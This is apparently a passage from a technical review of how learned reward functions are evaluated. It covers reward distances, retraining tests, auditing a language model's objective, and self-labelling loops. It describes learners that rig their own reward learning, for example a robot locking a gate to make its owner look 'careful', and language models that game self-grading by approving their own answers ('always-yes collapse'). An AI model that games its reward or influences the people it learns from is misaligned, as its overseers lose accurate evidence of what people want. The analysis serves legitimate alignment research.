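| L, ending at the back door (paths changed) | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| S, ending at the front gate (paths changed) | −0.5 | 0.5 |

If the coverage distribution contains only today's transitions, the correlation is 1 and the distance is 0. If all four transitions are equally common, the correlation is 0 and the distance is 0.707. If the distribution contains only the changed paths, the distance is 1. EPIC therefore detects this error only if the coverage distribution includes walks that nobody can take today.

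Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to show the same weakness in a maze. Mirage equals the true reward except near one rarely visited spot, where it is higher than at the goal. An agent trained on Mirage did very badly, but the EPIC distance between Mirage and the true reward was only 0.017 on transitions from random movement and 0.00005 on transitions from an expert. Mixing random and expert movement reached the spot more often and raised the distance to 0.397.

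Gleave and colleagues also prove that an agent that is optimal for $R_2$ has a regret under $R_1$ of at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_1 \rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_1,R_2),$$

where $\lVert R_1 \rVert_2$ measures the overall size of the reward. $K$ is large if the optimal policies often make transitions that are rare in the coverage distribution. For a park with 1,000 squares and four directions, covering all conceivable transitions equally allows $K$ to reach 4 million, which makes the bound too loose to be useful. The distance may still rank rewards correctly.

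### What DARD and STARC corrected

EPIC draws $S$ and $S'$ independently, so it evaluates rewards on impossible transitions, such as a robot jumping across a room. It does this deliberately because such transitions might become possible in another environment. But a learned reward has never been fitted to them, so its values there are close to arbitrary.

*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) introduces DARD, a distance between rewards that draws next states from a model of the environment, so that nearly all the transitions it uses could really happen. In one test, a simulated arm had to reach a target. Measured by EPIC, an earlier distance, a reward learned from comparisons was closer to the true reward (0.165) than one fitted to known reward values (0.182). But agents trained on the reward learned from comparisons scored only 32.8,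 while those trained on the fitted reward scored 82.3, close to the 82.4 for the true reward. Measured by DARD, the fitted reward was correctly the closer of the two (0.050 against 0.064).

DARD works only if the environment stays mostly the same. Wulfe and colleagues also found it unsuitable for cases where nearby transitions all have almost equal rewards, as when a robot moves in very small steps, because noise in the learned reward then dominates the comparison.

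Skalse and colleagues raise a different objection to both distances, which is that a small distance does not guarantee a small loss relative to what is at stake. The EPIC bound depends on the size of the reward, and a reward can be large even if every policy earns almost the same return. For DARD, there is no regret bound at all. Their own family of distances, Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC), removes potentials and also any shifting of reward between the possible outcomes of an action. One way to do this is to choose a fixed policy $\pi$, such as random movement, and compute

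$$c(R)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R(s,a,s') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(s')\big],$$

where $V^\pi$ is the expected return of $\pi$ from each state. The remaining steps divide each result by its size and measure how far apart the two are.

Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be the expected returns under two rewards, and consider every pair of policies for which $J_2(\pi_2) \ge J_2(\pi_1)$, so that someone relying on the second reward might replace $\pi_1$ with $\pi_2$. For any STARC distance $d$, there are positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ such that

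$$c_1\, d \;\le\; \max_{\pi_1,\pi_2} \frac{J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2)}{\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)} \;\le\; c_2\, d,$$

provided that the first reward does not value all policies equally. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss. The lower bound is possible because a STARC distance belongs to one environment. The front-gate reward has distance 0 from the truth today and the greatest possible distance after the paths change.

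Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states. Regret had a correlation of 0.856 with a STARC distance, 0.778 with EPIC and 0.782 with DARD. Distance estimates are less reliable in continuous environments. In a simulated arm task, the estimated distance from the true reward was 0.90 for an equivalent reward, which should have been at 0, compared with 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the exact opposite. The estimates ranked the three rewards correctly, but someone who saw only the 0.90 might have rejected a reward equivalent to the true one.

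All three distances need a true reward to compare with. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) notes that people use reward learning precisely when nobody can write the true reward down, so these distances are mainly useful for benchmarks. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing learned rewards with one another and trusting the larger clusters. Agreement between learned rewards is limited evidence, though, because methods that share a demonstrator model can make the same mistake.

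### Training a fresh agent

Many methods train an agent and a reward together, and researchers often report how well that agent performs. A stricter test is to freeze the reward and train a new agent on it from scratch. The two agents' performance can differ enormously. Gleave and colleagues tested several rewards in a maze, including two from adversarial IRL (AIRL).

| Source of the reward | EPIC distance from the truth | Agent trained alongside it | New agent, same maze | New agent, wall moved |
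|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | – | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Fitted to known reward values | 0.026 | – | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Comparisons | 0.057 | – | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.404 | −5.4 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.894 | −5.1 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The agents trained alongside the two AIRL rewards perform as well as an agent trained on the true reward, but a new agent trained on either AIRL reward fails, even in the original maze.

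McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied why this happens, using rewards learned from simulated comparisons rather than demonstrations. In HalfCheetah, a running task, they trained the original agent for between one million and eight million steps while the reward was being learned. With more training, this agent did better, but new agents trained on the resulting reward did worse. This is probably because a well-trained agent produces mostly good behaviour to compare, so the reward network is trained on few examples of the clumsy behaviour every new agent starts with.

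In a second test, the agent had to stay inside one of two rooms. It rarely visited the other room, where the learned reward was sometimes spuriously high. Some new agents pursued these high values and earned almost no true reward. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five reward networks, the spurious values shrank and every new agent did at least as well as the original. They caution that the environments were simple, and that extra training of the original agent did not cause the same problem in the small tabular ones.

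In *EvIL*, Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) later reported the same failure in IRL itself. Rewards from standard deep IRL methods consistently failed to produce optimal agents when training restarted from scratch, even in the environment where the demonstrations came from. They attribute this to a shortcut in many newer methods, which train the agent for only a few steps before changing the reward again, whereas classical methods trained an agent fully on each candidate reward. As a result, the final reward has never been used to train an agent from beginning to end.

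The earlier walk-home example with a refitted classifier is an extreme case. The agent ended up taking L exactly as often as the person did, so an ideal classifier can no longer distinguish the agent's choices from the person's and scores both routes 0.5. The agent has learned the right habits, but the final reward is the same for both routes, so a new agent could learn nothing from it.

Averaging several reward networks, resetting the agent at random during training, and using a more stable loss all made retraining more effective. Even a correct reward can be very slow to learn from, so Sapora and colleagues also search for a potential that speeds up retraining without changing which policy is best.

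The most recent retraining results are better, with one exception. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a method that uses feedback to correct a flawed reward. New agents trained on the corrected rewards were near-optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic, but performance in glucose monitoring deteriorated when training ran much longer than it had during the correction. The paper recommends training for the same number of steps as during the correction. This keeps performance high, but the reward is reliable only under limited optimisation.

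Training a new agent on an inferred reward can make a good reward look bad if the reinforcement learning algorithm is too weak to optimise it. It can also make a bad reward look good. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a learner that wrongly ranks C above B. The error stays hidden as long as the agent can reach A. The front-gate reward passes for the same reason, since a new agent trained on it today will take L every time.

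### Changing the environment

If A becomes unreachable, the agent in that example goes to C, the user's least favourite option, which reveals the error. Similarly, an agent with the front-gate reward crosses the flowerbed once the garden paths change. Testing an agent in a changed environment is therefore a stronger check than retraining it in the environment the data came from, but only if the change affects something the reward has wrong.

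Michaud and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward in a small grid, where an agent earns 1 for covering a goal block in one of two corners. The network matched the true reward closely on ordinary transitions. To find out how it did this, the researchers measured which pixels affected its output, then gave it hand-made images. When an image had no goal block anywhere, the network returned about 1 instead of 0. It had apparently learned the rule "0 if a goal block is visible, otherwise 1", which works on ordinary transitions only because the agent hides the block by standing on it.

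Michaud and colleagues then put a goal in both corners. The network's outputs were badly wrong because one block always stayed visible, yet agents trained on them did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. They point out that an object that removed all the goals would have been disastrous, because the reward would send the agent straight to it. Inspecting the reward exposed a fault that the agents' performance in the changed environment had not, but inspection alone could not predict whether the fault would affect behaviour.

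If the demonstrator is human, we can observe that person in the changed environment instead of an agent, so we don't need to know the true reward. After the paths change, the true reward and the front-gate reward favour opposite routes. At $\beta = 1$, it takes about a week of walks, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1 for the true reward. This assumes the person understands where the paths now lead.

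### Asking the demonstrator

Asking the demonstrator may be the quickest way to check an inferred preference. One such question is "Would you still take the long route if it ended at the back door?" A question can describe an environment that would be expensive or dangerous to build. It can also reveal a false belief that might stay hidden even if the environment were changed. For example, the hurried walker who thinks S is closed will say so. In the warehouse study by Carreno-Medrano and colleagues, one question could have established whether the person who took the longest path was avoiding the restricted areas or steering badly.

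Researchers can also check labels by asking the demonstrators. Suppose a learner has labelled thousands of walks by purpose, and a researcher asks the walkers the purpose of 100 walks chosen at random. If 90 labels are right, the true accuracy is probably between 83% and 94%. Asking could also reveal errors that switching to another known task would not fix, such as the label "spare the flowers" for someone who went to post a letter.

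People who are asked what they want may not know in enough detail. Gleave and colleagues note that some rewards are too complex for users to introspect on. People may also give the answer that sounds best. Answers are also behaviour, so interpreting them requires an assumption about how preferences produce them, such as that people mostly tell the truth. That assumption is often more plausible than a formula for how people walk, and one can be wrong when the other is right.

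### The Alignment Auditor

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, combine several of these tests to infer a language model's objective. Each demonstrator is an "expert", a baseline model they trained with reinforcement learning to write fewer toxic continuations. They know the training reward $R^*$, which came from a toxicity classifier. On a fixed set of high-risk prompts, between 12% and 26% of the baselines' continuations were toxic, and training reduced this to 2% or less for most models.

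The audit has three stages:

1. Both models continue the same prompts, usually with about 20 tokens. From these pairs the learner infers a posterior over rewards of the form $R_\theta(o) = \theta \cdot \phi(o)$, where $\phi(o)$ is a list of features taken from the language model's internal states.
2. The learner splits the pairs into five rounds and uses each round's posterior as the next round's prior. The auditors check whether the posterior narrows and whether its uncertainty is higher for unusual text.
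3. The auditors train the baseline model on the mean of the posterior and compare the outcome with training on $R^*$.

In the first stage, the prior on the weights is Gaussian and the likelihood is the Boltzmann formula with two options:

$$P(o^+ \succ o^- \mid \theta) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-\alpha\,\theta\cdot\Delta\big)}, \qquad \Delta = \phi(o^+) - \phi(o^-).$$

Here $o^+$ is the expert's answer, $o^-$ is the baseline's and $\alpha$ is a fixed constant. The learner approximates the posterior with a Gaussian in which all weights are independent. The table gives the results for Llama-3.2-1B, a model with one billion parameters.

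| Measure | One round | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's answer gets the higher reward | 76.0% | 75.2% |
| Non-toxic text gets a higher reward than toxic text | 79.5% | 83.2% |
| Log-determinant of the posterior covariance | −196 | −897 |
| Uncertainty about single texts due to the reward | 0.127 | 0.068 |

For an eight-billion-parameter model, the first two figures after five rounds were 77.3% and 91.6%. The method worked less well when the training reward was a helpfulness score, and those figures were about 73% and 70%.

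### Labels that record which model wrote the answer

The label "preferred" means only that the expert wrote the answer, since nobody judged which answer in a pair was better. The expert's answer gets this label even when neither answer is toxic, which must be common because few of the baselines' continuations were toxic.

Such labels can still contain the right information. Take two answers $x$ and $y$ to the same prompt, one from each model. If $\pi_E$ and $\pi_B$ are the expert and the baseline, the probability that the expert wrote $x$ is

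$$\frac{\pi_E(x)\,\pi_B(y)}{\pi_E(x)\,\pi_B(y) + \pi_E(y)\,\pi_B(x)} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(h(x)-h(y))}}, \qquad h(o) = \log\frac{\pi_E(o)}{\pi_B(o)}.$$

This has the same form as the likelihood above, so the best-fitting reward is proportional to $h$. The expert's training maximised $R^*$ minus $\kappa$ times the KL divergence from a frozen reference model. If that reference is the baseline and training reached the exact optimum, then $\pi_E(o)$ is proportional to $\pi_B(o)\,e^{R^*(o)/\kappa}$, and $h$ equals $R^*/\kappa$ plus a constant for each prompt, which cancels within a pair. Knowing who wrote each answer would then be enough to recover the training reward up to scale.

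Real training stops short of the optimum and has side effects. If the expert also writes shorter sentences, $h$ will include a preference for them. The 75.2% in the table therefore measures how well the reward separates two models. PARED's results showed that a reward can separate models well and still be only modestly useful for choosing between answers. The 83.2% is better evidence because it compares the reward with toxicity itself.

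The calibration figures for pairs are hard to interpret. Bou and colleagues report an average squared error of 0.0528 for the predicted probabilities. Under the usual definitions, every wrongly ordered pair has a squared error of at least 0.25, so with 24.8% of pairs in the wrong order, the average would be at least 0.062. The two figures must have been computed from different labels, or a later rescaling must have moved some probabilities across 50%.

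### Why the posterior narrows whatever the labels are

Bou and colleagues treat the fall in the log-determinant as direct evidence that ambiguity is shrinking, and write that a rise would indicate conflicting data or a misspecified reward. But under their equations, the log-determinant cannot rise if the optimisation is exact.

Let $p_i$ be the predicted probability for pair $i$. The second derivative of its log-likelihood with respect to weight $\theta_j$ is

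$$-\alpha^2\, p_i(1-p_i)\,\Delta_{ij}^2,$$

which is never positive, so the log-likelihood is concave. Swapping the label replaces $\Delta_i$ with $-\Delta_i$ and $p_i$ with $1-p_i$, and this leaves the expression unchanged.

In each round, the learner maximises the average log-likelihood under its Gaussian $q$, minus the KL divergence from the prior. Let $u_j$ be the prior variance of weight $j$ and $v_j$ its new variance. The terms that depend on $v_j$ are

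$$\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\sum_i \log p_i\Big] + \tfrac12 \log v_j - \frac{v_j}{2u_j}.$$

For a Gaussian, the derivative of an average with respect to the variance is half the average second derivative. Setting the total derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{1}{v_j} = \frac{1}{u_j} + \alpha^2 \sum_i \mathbb{E}_q\big[p_i(1-p_i)\big]\,\Delta_{ij}^2.$$

The last term is positive if feature $j$ differs within at least one pair, so the variance of that feature's weight falls in every round. The log-determinant is the sum of the logarithms of the variances, so it falls too, and the labels affect only how fast this happens.

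Consistent labels can narrow the posterior less than random ones. Suppose there is one weight with prior variance 1, $\alpha = 1$, and 100 pairs that all differ by 1 on the feature. If the labels are split evenly, as coin flips roughly would be, the weight stays near 0, each $p_i$ is near one half, and the variance falls to 0.04. If all the labels agree, the weight rises to about 3.4, the predictions become confident, and the variance falls only to 0.23. In both cases the learner becomes more certain of the best-fitting weight without learning whether that weight describes anyone's preferences.

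The changes in the table are also smaller than they look. Llama-3.2-1B's internal states have 2,048 dimensions. If the reward has one weight for each, the drop in log-determinant from −196 to −897 reduces a typical weight's standard deviation by about 16%. Bou and colleagues count the larger model's log-determinant of −1,285 as an improvement, but it covers 4,096 dimensions, so the posterior is wider per weight than the smaller model's. Splitting the data into rounds adds no information, since exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior in five steps as in one.

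One of the uncertainty checks has a similar flaw. Bou and colleagues found a correlation of 0.989 between the variance of a text's reward and its distance from the training data. But under this posterior the variance is $\sum_j v_j\,\phi_j(o)^2$, and they had centred the features on zero, so text with unusual features gets a high variance by construction. The variance is still useful for flagging strange inputs. When Bou and colleagues planted irrelevant keywords, it separated marked from unmarked text 86–88% of the time, compared with 63–71% for the mean reward, while the toxicity classifier did little better than chance. They did not compare the variance with plain distance from the training data, which might have done as well.

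### What the retraining stage adds

The third stage tests the inferred reward by training a model on it, so the result does not depend on how far the posterior narrowed or on the accuracy on pairs. The baseline model's toxicity on held-out prompts fell by about as much when it was trained on the reward from any of rounds two to five as when it was trained on $R^*$.

The model trained on the first-round reward avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And", and its training was unstable. Only retraining exposed this problem, because the first-round reward had ranked pairs slightly more accurately than the five-round reward. This failure is the best evidence in the paper that the later rewards capture something the first one missed.

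It does not show that the narrower posterior was the cause, because retraining uses only the posterior mean. By the second round the learner had seen twice as many pairs, which would improve the mean whether or not the variance was computed. Testing this would require training on a mean estimated from the same amount of data but with a wider posterior.

The retraining also used the same starting model and the same kind of prompts as the original training, with the same toxicity classifier as the standard. A reward that had picked up a harmless side effect of the expert's training could pass this test. Bou and colleagues could tell that the retraining had worked because they had a run on the true reward for comparison. An auditor who does not know how a model was trained has no such run and would have to judge the retrained model's answers directly.

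## When labels made by the learner become circular

When a learner writes its own labels, a label is circular if the learner counts it as evidence even though it follows from what the learner had already assumed or used as evidence. A circular label may still be correct, but it provides no new evidence.

### Counting one walk three times

Suppose a learner assumes $\beta = 1$, starts with even odds that a person is careful, and sees that person take the long route (L) once. The probability that the person is careful rises to 0.731. The learner then labels the walk "careful", adds the labelled walk to its data as if it were new, and updates again.

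| Times the learner counts the walk | Probability of "careful" |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 |
| 2 | 0.881 |
| 3 | 0.953 |
| 10 | 0.99995 |

Three real walks by the long route would also give 0.953. But if half of all walkers are careful, 73.1% of those who take the long route on a given evening are careful, however often the learner processes the record.

Bayes' theorem shows what the second update should have been. Let $D$ be the data already counted and $\hat y$ the new label. The label should multiply the odds of "careful" by

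$$\frac{P(\hat y \mid \text{careful}, D)}{P(\hat y \mid \text{hurried}, D)}.$$

The learner computed the label $\hat y$ from $D$, so given $D$, the label is the same whichever reward the person has. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the label should not change the odds. A neighbour's opinion would change them, because a neighbour who knows the person is more likely to call them careful if they are careful.

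A learner that computed exact posteriors would gain nothing from its own labels. Neural networks do not extract all the information in their data, so training on such labels can still help them. The labels can also encode an assumption the designers made, as D-REX's rankings do.

Labels become circular most simply when the learner reuses evidence. They can also become circular when the learner alternates between labelling data and fitting a reward to the labels, influences the behaviour it learns from, or grades its own output.

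### Alternating between labels and a fitted reward

Expectation-maximisation alternates between labelling the trajectories and fitting the reward. It does not count any evidence twice, because each round returns to the original trajectories and the label probabilities for each trajectory add up to 1. The inference becomes circular when the learner treats its labels as known and then judges the reward by how well it fits them.

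Suppose 20 people each walk home once, and none of them has any preference between the routes. Ten take the long route and ten take the short one. The learner labels everyone who took the long route "careful" and everyone who took the short route "hurried", then fits a reward to each group. Because the routes determine the labels, the fit is perfect and relabelling changes nothing, but the same rule would separate the groups just as well if everyone had chosen a route by flipping a coin.

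A second walk by each person would expose the problem. The table shows how often the people labelled "careful" after their first walk take L.

| Who the walkers are | First walk | Second walk |
|---|---|---|
| All indifferent | 100% | 50% |
| Half careful, half hurried, β = 1 | 100% | 60.7% |

The figure of 60.7% is $0.731^2 + 0.269^2$. Even where the two groups are real, they differ far less than the labels suggest.

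### Influencing the person one learns from

A learner that acts while it is learning can change the behaviour it observes. Suppose a household robot can lock the gate to the short route, which forces everyone to take L. If the robot still treats each walk as a free choice, after ten evenings it will confidently infer that its owner is careful. If a careful owner is also easier to satisfy, locking the gate increases the reward the robot expects to earn.

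Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define two conditions that a learning process should meet to avoid this. Let $h$ be the complete history of the agent's actions and observations, $\pi$ its policy, and $P(R \mid h)$ the probability that the process gives to reward $R$ after that history. The process is *unriggable* if the expected reward function it ends up with,

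$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h)\, R,$$

is the same for every policy, from any point onwards. The agent can still learn, but it cannot expect to push the conclusion in a direction of its choice.

If the robot starts at even odds and the gate is open, it expects its probability of "careful" after one evening to be $0.5 \times 0.731 + 0.5 \times 0.269 = 0.5$. If the gate is locked, it expects 0.731. The robot can therefore raise the expected probability by locking the gate, which makes its learning process riggable. A robot that took the lock into account would give L a probability of 1 under both rewards, so its estimate would stay at 0.5 and it would have nothing to gain from locking the gate.

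The stronger condition is that the process is *uninfluenceable*. This means that the environment alone determines the correct reward, and the history only helps the agent find out which environment $\mu$ it is in:

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h).$$

Bayesian inference about a fixed preference has this form if the likelihood accounts for the agent's own actions.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the conditions with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts the answer as their own reward. The banker's reward is much easier to earn. If the parents always agree, asking either one reveals a fact about the world, and the process is uninfluenceable. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can determine the answer by choosing which parent to ask, so the process is riggable. If each parent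 is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable because the choice of parent doesn't change the odds. It is still influenceable, because the choice of parent determines the reward whenever the parents disagree.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse: any unriggable process leads to the same expected rewards as some uninfluenceable one, if the set of possible environments is large enough. An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two rewards without swapping sides. The odds of each reward remain one half, but the agent is now rewarded for losing, which is much easier.

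A riggable process can make an agent accept a loss under every reward it is considering. Suppose being a banker is worth 10, being a doctor is worth 1, and asking the mother reduces either reward by 1. The child still asks her and gets 9, even though asking the father would have been better under both rewards. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process behaves like this after some relabelling of its rewards.

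They also trained simulated agents on a small grid where each step carries a penalty of 0.1. The correct reward is whatever the mother would say it is. The standard agent adopts the first answer it gets. The "counterfactual" agent pursues the reward it would have learned by going straight to the mother, whether or not it actually goes to her.

| What the parents would say | Standard agent, by its own estimate | Standard agent, by the correct reward | Counterfactual agent |
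|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the second row, the standard agent knows that both parents would say "doctor", so it avoids asking them. It remains formally undecided and pursues the banker's money.

The counterfactual approach works for any learning process. The robot would estimate which route its owner would have taken if it had left the gate alone. It could still lock the gate, but it would learn nothing from the resulting walks. This approach requires a good model of what would have happened. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable, so protecting against manipulation conflicts with being able to correct the learner later.

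Preferences themselves can also change, partly because of the system learning them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that methods that assume fixed preferences may reward a system for influencing people in ways they would not want. It compares eight definitions of alignment that allow preferences to change. Each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious, so there may be no simple rule for which version of a person should supply the labels.

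### Grading one's own answers

The clearest recent evidence of circular labels comes from language models that train on their own judgements. These studies are about self-training in general and involve no demonstrators. Most of the tasks have known correct answers, so wrong labels are easier to spot.

One popular method, test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), samples several answers to a question and rewards those that match the most common one. Voting helps when the model's errors are scattered across different answers. But if a model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time, taking more samples makes the label more consistent and more often wrong. A vote among three samples picks the wrong answer 64.8% of the time, and a vote among 15 does so 78.7% of the time.

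Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, analyse what happens when a model trains on such labels. In the simplest version, the reward for answer $i$ is the probability $p_i$ that another sample agrees with it. Under one standard form of training, the probabilities then change according to

$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i - p_j.$$

The answer that is most common at the start therefore becomes more and more common, until the model gives only that answer. Raising the sampling temperature changes how fast this happens but not the final result.

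Exploration terms, which keep the model's answers spread out, can prevent the collapse. With $n$ possible answers and a pull of strength $c$ towards giving them all equally often, the model almost always commits to a single answer if $c < 1/n$ and never does if $c > n/(4(n-1))$. Between these thresholds, the outcome depends on where the model starts. However, Hwang and Hwang prove that a term which treats all answers alike preserves their order. Such a term can keep the correct answer among the samples, but it cannot move that answer ahead of a wrong majority without a signal from elsewhere, such as a verifier.

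They also trained a small language model on 128 maths problems, chosen so that its most common answer was initially wrong on half of them. One version included a bonus for rare answers.

| Measure | Before training | TTRL | TTRL with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on a single try | 35.4% | 48.1% | 36.5% |
| Correct answer among 32 samples | not reported | 56.1% | 71.0% |
| Correct after a separate model picks one of 32 | 60.3% | 52.6% | 56.9% |

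TTRL brought single-try accuracy close to 50%, about what one would expect if the model always gave its initial majority answer. In doing so, it lost correct answers that a better judge could have found. When a separate model chose among the answers, samples from the model before TTRL gave the best results.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) compared several rewards of this kind, including ones based on a model's confidence in its own words. All of them sharpened the model's initial preferences, and performance rose and then fell with every method. When it fell depended mainly on how well the model's initial confidence matched correctness, rather than on engineering choices. Training on small datasets avoided the fall.

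A model can also judge its answers directly instead of taking a vote. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) turned each instruction into a checklist and had the model judge whether its own answer met each item. The reward was the share of items the model judged as met. On IFEval, a test of following instructions that a program can check, the model's score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 training steps. Dash and colleagues call this "always-yes collapse", in which the model learns to approve nearly everything.

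The gradient of the expected reward shows why. When the same parameters $\theta$ produce both the answer $y$ and its score $r_\theta(y)$,

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r_\theta(y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\, r_\theta(y)\big].$$

The first term makes highly scored answers more likely. The second raises the scores of answers the model already gives, which increases the measured reward without improving the answers.

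Freezing the judge prevents inflated scores, but that is not enough to improve the learner if the judge has no information that the learner lacks. When Dash and colleagues used a frozen copy of the initial model as the judge, the score after 200 steps was 73.8%, so it had neither collapsed nor improved. With two larger models as judges, it rose to 82.4% and 84.0%.

He and colleagues are more optimistic about self-verification. They report preliminary evidence of sustained improvement on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. The two results may be compatible, because substituting a number into an equation can reveal an error the model hadn't detected, while a general judgement about an answer is more likely to repeat the misunderstanding that produced the answer.

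A learner can avoid collapse even without a check of this kind. *ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to judge which of two answers people would prefer, using only labels the model made itself. Each label combined the model's current judgements with its labels from earlier rounds, and the model abstained when the two cancelled out. It also received a small extra reward for explanations that resembled one another. The table gives average scores on five outside benchmarks.

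| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 70.9 |
| Majority-vote labels | 69.5 | 71.7 |
| Supplied labels | 69.8 | 72.5 |
| ConsistRM | 71.0 | 73.5 |

These models were already right more often than not, which is when He and colleagues expect sharpening to help. Training lasted only four passes through the data, so the results do not rule out a decline with more training.

### Self-made labels anchored to real users

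Xu, Wei and colleagues use self-made labels to learn the preferences of individual people, which is closer to the problem of inferring what a demonstrator wants. Their method, which Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) present in *PerSPL*, starts with a few real comparisons from each user, who has chosen between two answers to the same prompt. It also has a large pool of single answers that nobody has rated. It works in rounds:

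1. Train a reward model on the real comparisons.
2. For each user, fit a curve that converts the model's scores into the probability that the user would prefer an answer. This step uses only the user's real comparisons.
3. Use the curve to label answers from the pool as preferred or rejected by that user, leaving out the uncertain ones.
4. Restart the reward model from random values, train it on the real comparisons and the new labels together, and return to step 2.

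The difficulty arises in step 3 because comparisons determine only the gap between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Suppose a user's preferred and rejected answers score 101 and 100 on one prompt, and 1 and 0 on another. Both comparisons are correct, but any threshold that labels the answer scoring 1 "preferred" also labels the rejected answer scoring 100 "preferred". Adding a constant to both scores for a prompt changes none of the comparisons, much as adding potentials to a reward leaves behaviour unchanged. PerSPL therefore penalises the square of each pair's average score, which pulls the scores in both pairs towards 0.5 and −0.5.

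The next table shows how accurately the model predicted held-out choices by real users who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. Each known user had supplied 100 comparisons, and each new user had supplied 50.

| Training | Known users | New users |
|---|---|---|
| Real comparisons only | 69.5% | 69.7% |
| Real comparisons, centred scores | 69.4% | 69.5% |
| Real comparisons and self-made labels | 63.7% | 68.6% |
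| Real comparisons and self-made labels, centred scores | 70.7% | 70.1% |

Labels made by the learner lowered accuracy by almost six points without centring and raised it by 1.3 points with centring. Across four settings, two of them with simulated users, these labels lowered accuracy for known users by 2.9 to 6.5 points without centring and raised it by 0.5 to 1.8 points with centring. For new users, the gains were between 0 and 0.6 points, mostly within the margin of error.

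Xu and colleagues also tested PerSPL on 38 real users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. It predicted 83.0% of held-out choices for known users, with 25 comparisons from each, and 81.0% for new users, with 12 from each. The next best method overall reached 81.3% and 78.4%. They did not test PerSPL without self-made labels on these users, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from those labels.

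PerSPL works because real comparisons stay in the training data, set the threshold for each user, and provide the final test. It can't help a user who has supplied no comparisons. The answers in the pool also have to resemble those that people have judged. In a test with simulated users and 20% of the real labels deliberately reversed, self-made labels added 3.2 points when the same language models had written the pool and the judged answers, but only 0.7 when different models had written the whole pool.

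### Looking for what the loop cannot change

The difference between PerSPL and the failed loops suggests a practical test. The first step is to list everything that goes into a label and identify which inputs come from outside the loop and stay fixed while the learner trains. The second is to check the result on data that the loop never used.

A fixed input must also be able to contradict the learner's label. Dash and colleagues' checklists were fixed and written by a different model, but the model under training judged whether each item was met, so the checklists could not stop it from approving everything. In PerSPL, a user's real choice can show that the model's score is wrong. In other methods, the fixed input may be a set of known reward functions, as in hindsight relabelling, or someone else's demonstrations, as in PARED. If the only fixed inputs are the learner's starting beliefs and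 unlabelled data, the loop has no outside evidence of what anyone wanted.

Running the loop from different starting points is another easy check. In Hwang and Hwang's model, the final answer is whichever one led at the start, so starting with a different leader changes the result. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence than disagreement, because the runs may share the same mistaken assumption.

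The learner's own measure of success does not count as the second part of the test, because in always-yes collapse that measure improves while the answers get worse. Researchers need to set the test data aside before the first label is made. They should not keep adjusting the method until it does well on those data, since that makes the data part of the loop. For demonstrators, held-out walks alone may not be enough, because different preferences can predict the same walks.

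### How well the remedies work

**A few true labels.** Mixing true labels into every round limits how far a loop can drift. Suppose the learner's labels overstate the share of careful walkers by two percentage points more in each round. If a fraction $\lambda$ of the labels in every round is true, the error settles where

$$e = (1-\lambda)(e + 2), \qquad \text{so} \qquad e = \frac{2(1-\lambda)}{\lambda}.$$

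When half the labels are true, the error settles at 2 points, and when a tenth are true, it settles at 18. When none are true, the error grows until the learner labels everyone careful. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) proves a more general result for models that train on generated data. If the share of fixed real data is large enough, and the training losses are suitably smooth and convex, the loop converges to a single stable point, though the example shows that this point need not be the truth.

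Whether each label is correct also matters. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models on maths problems with majority-vote labels. The labels became less accurate during training, and then performance collapsed. Leaving out the wrong labels kept training stable, which suggests they caused the collapse.

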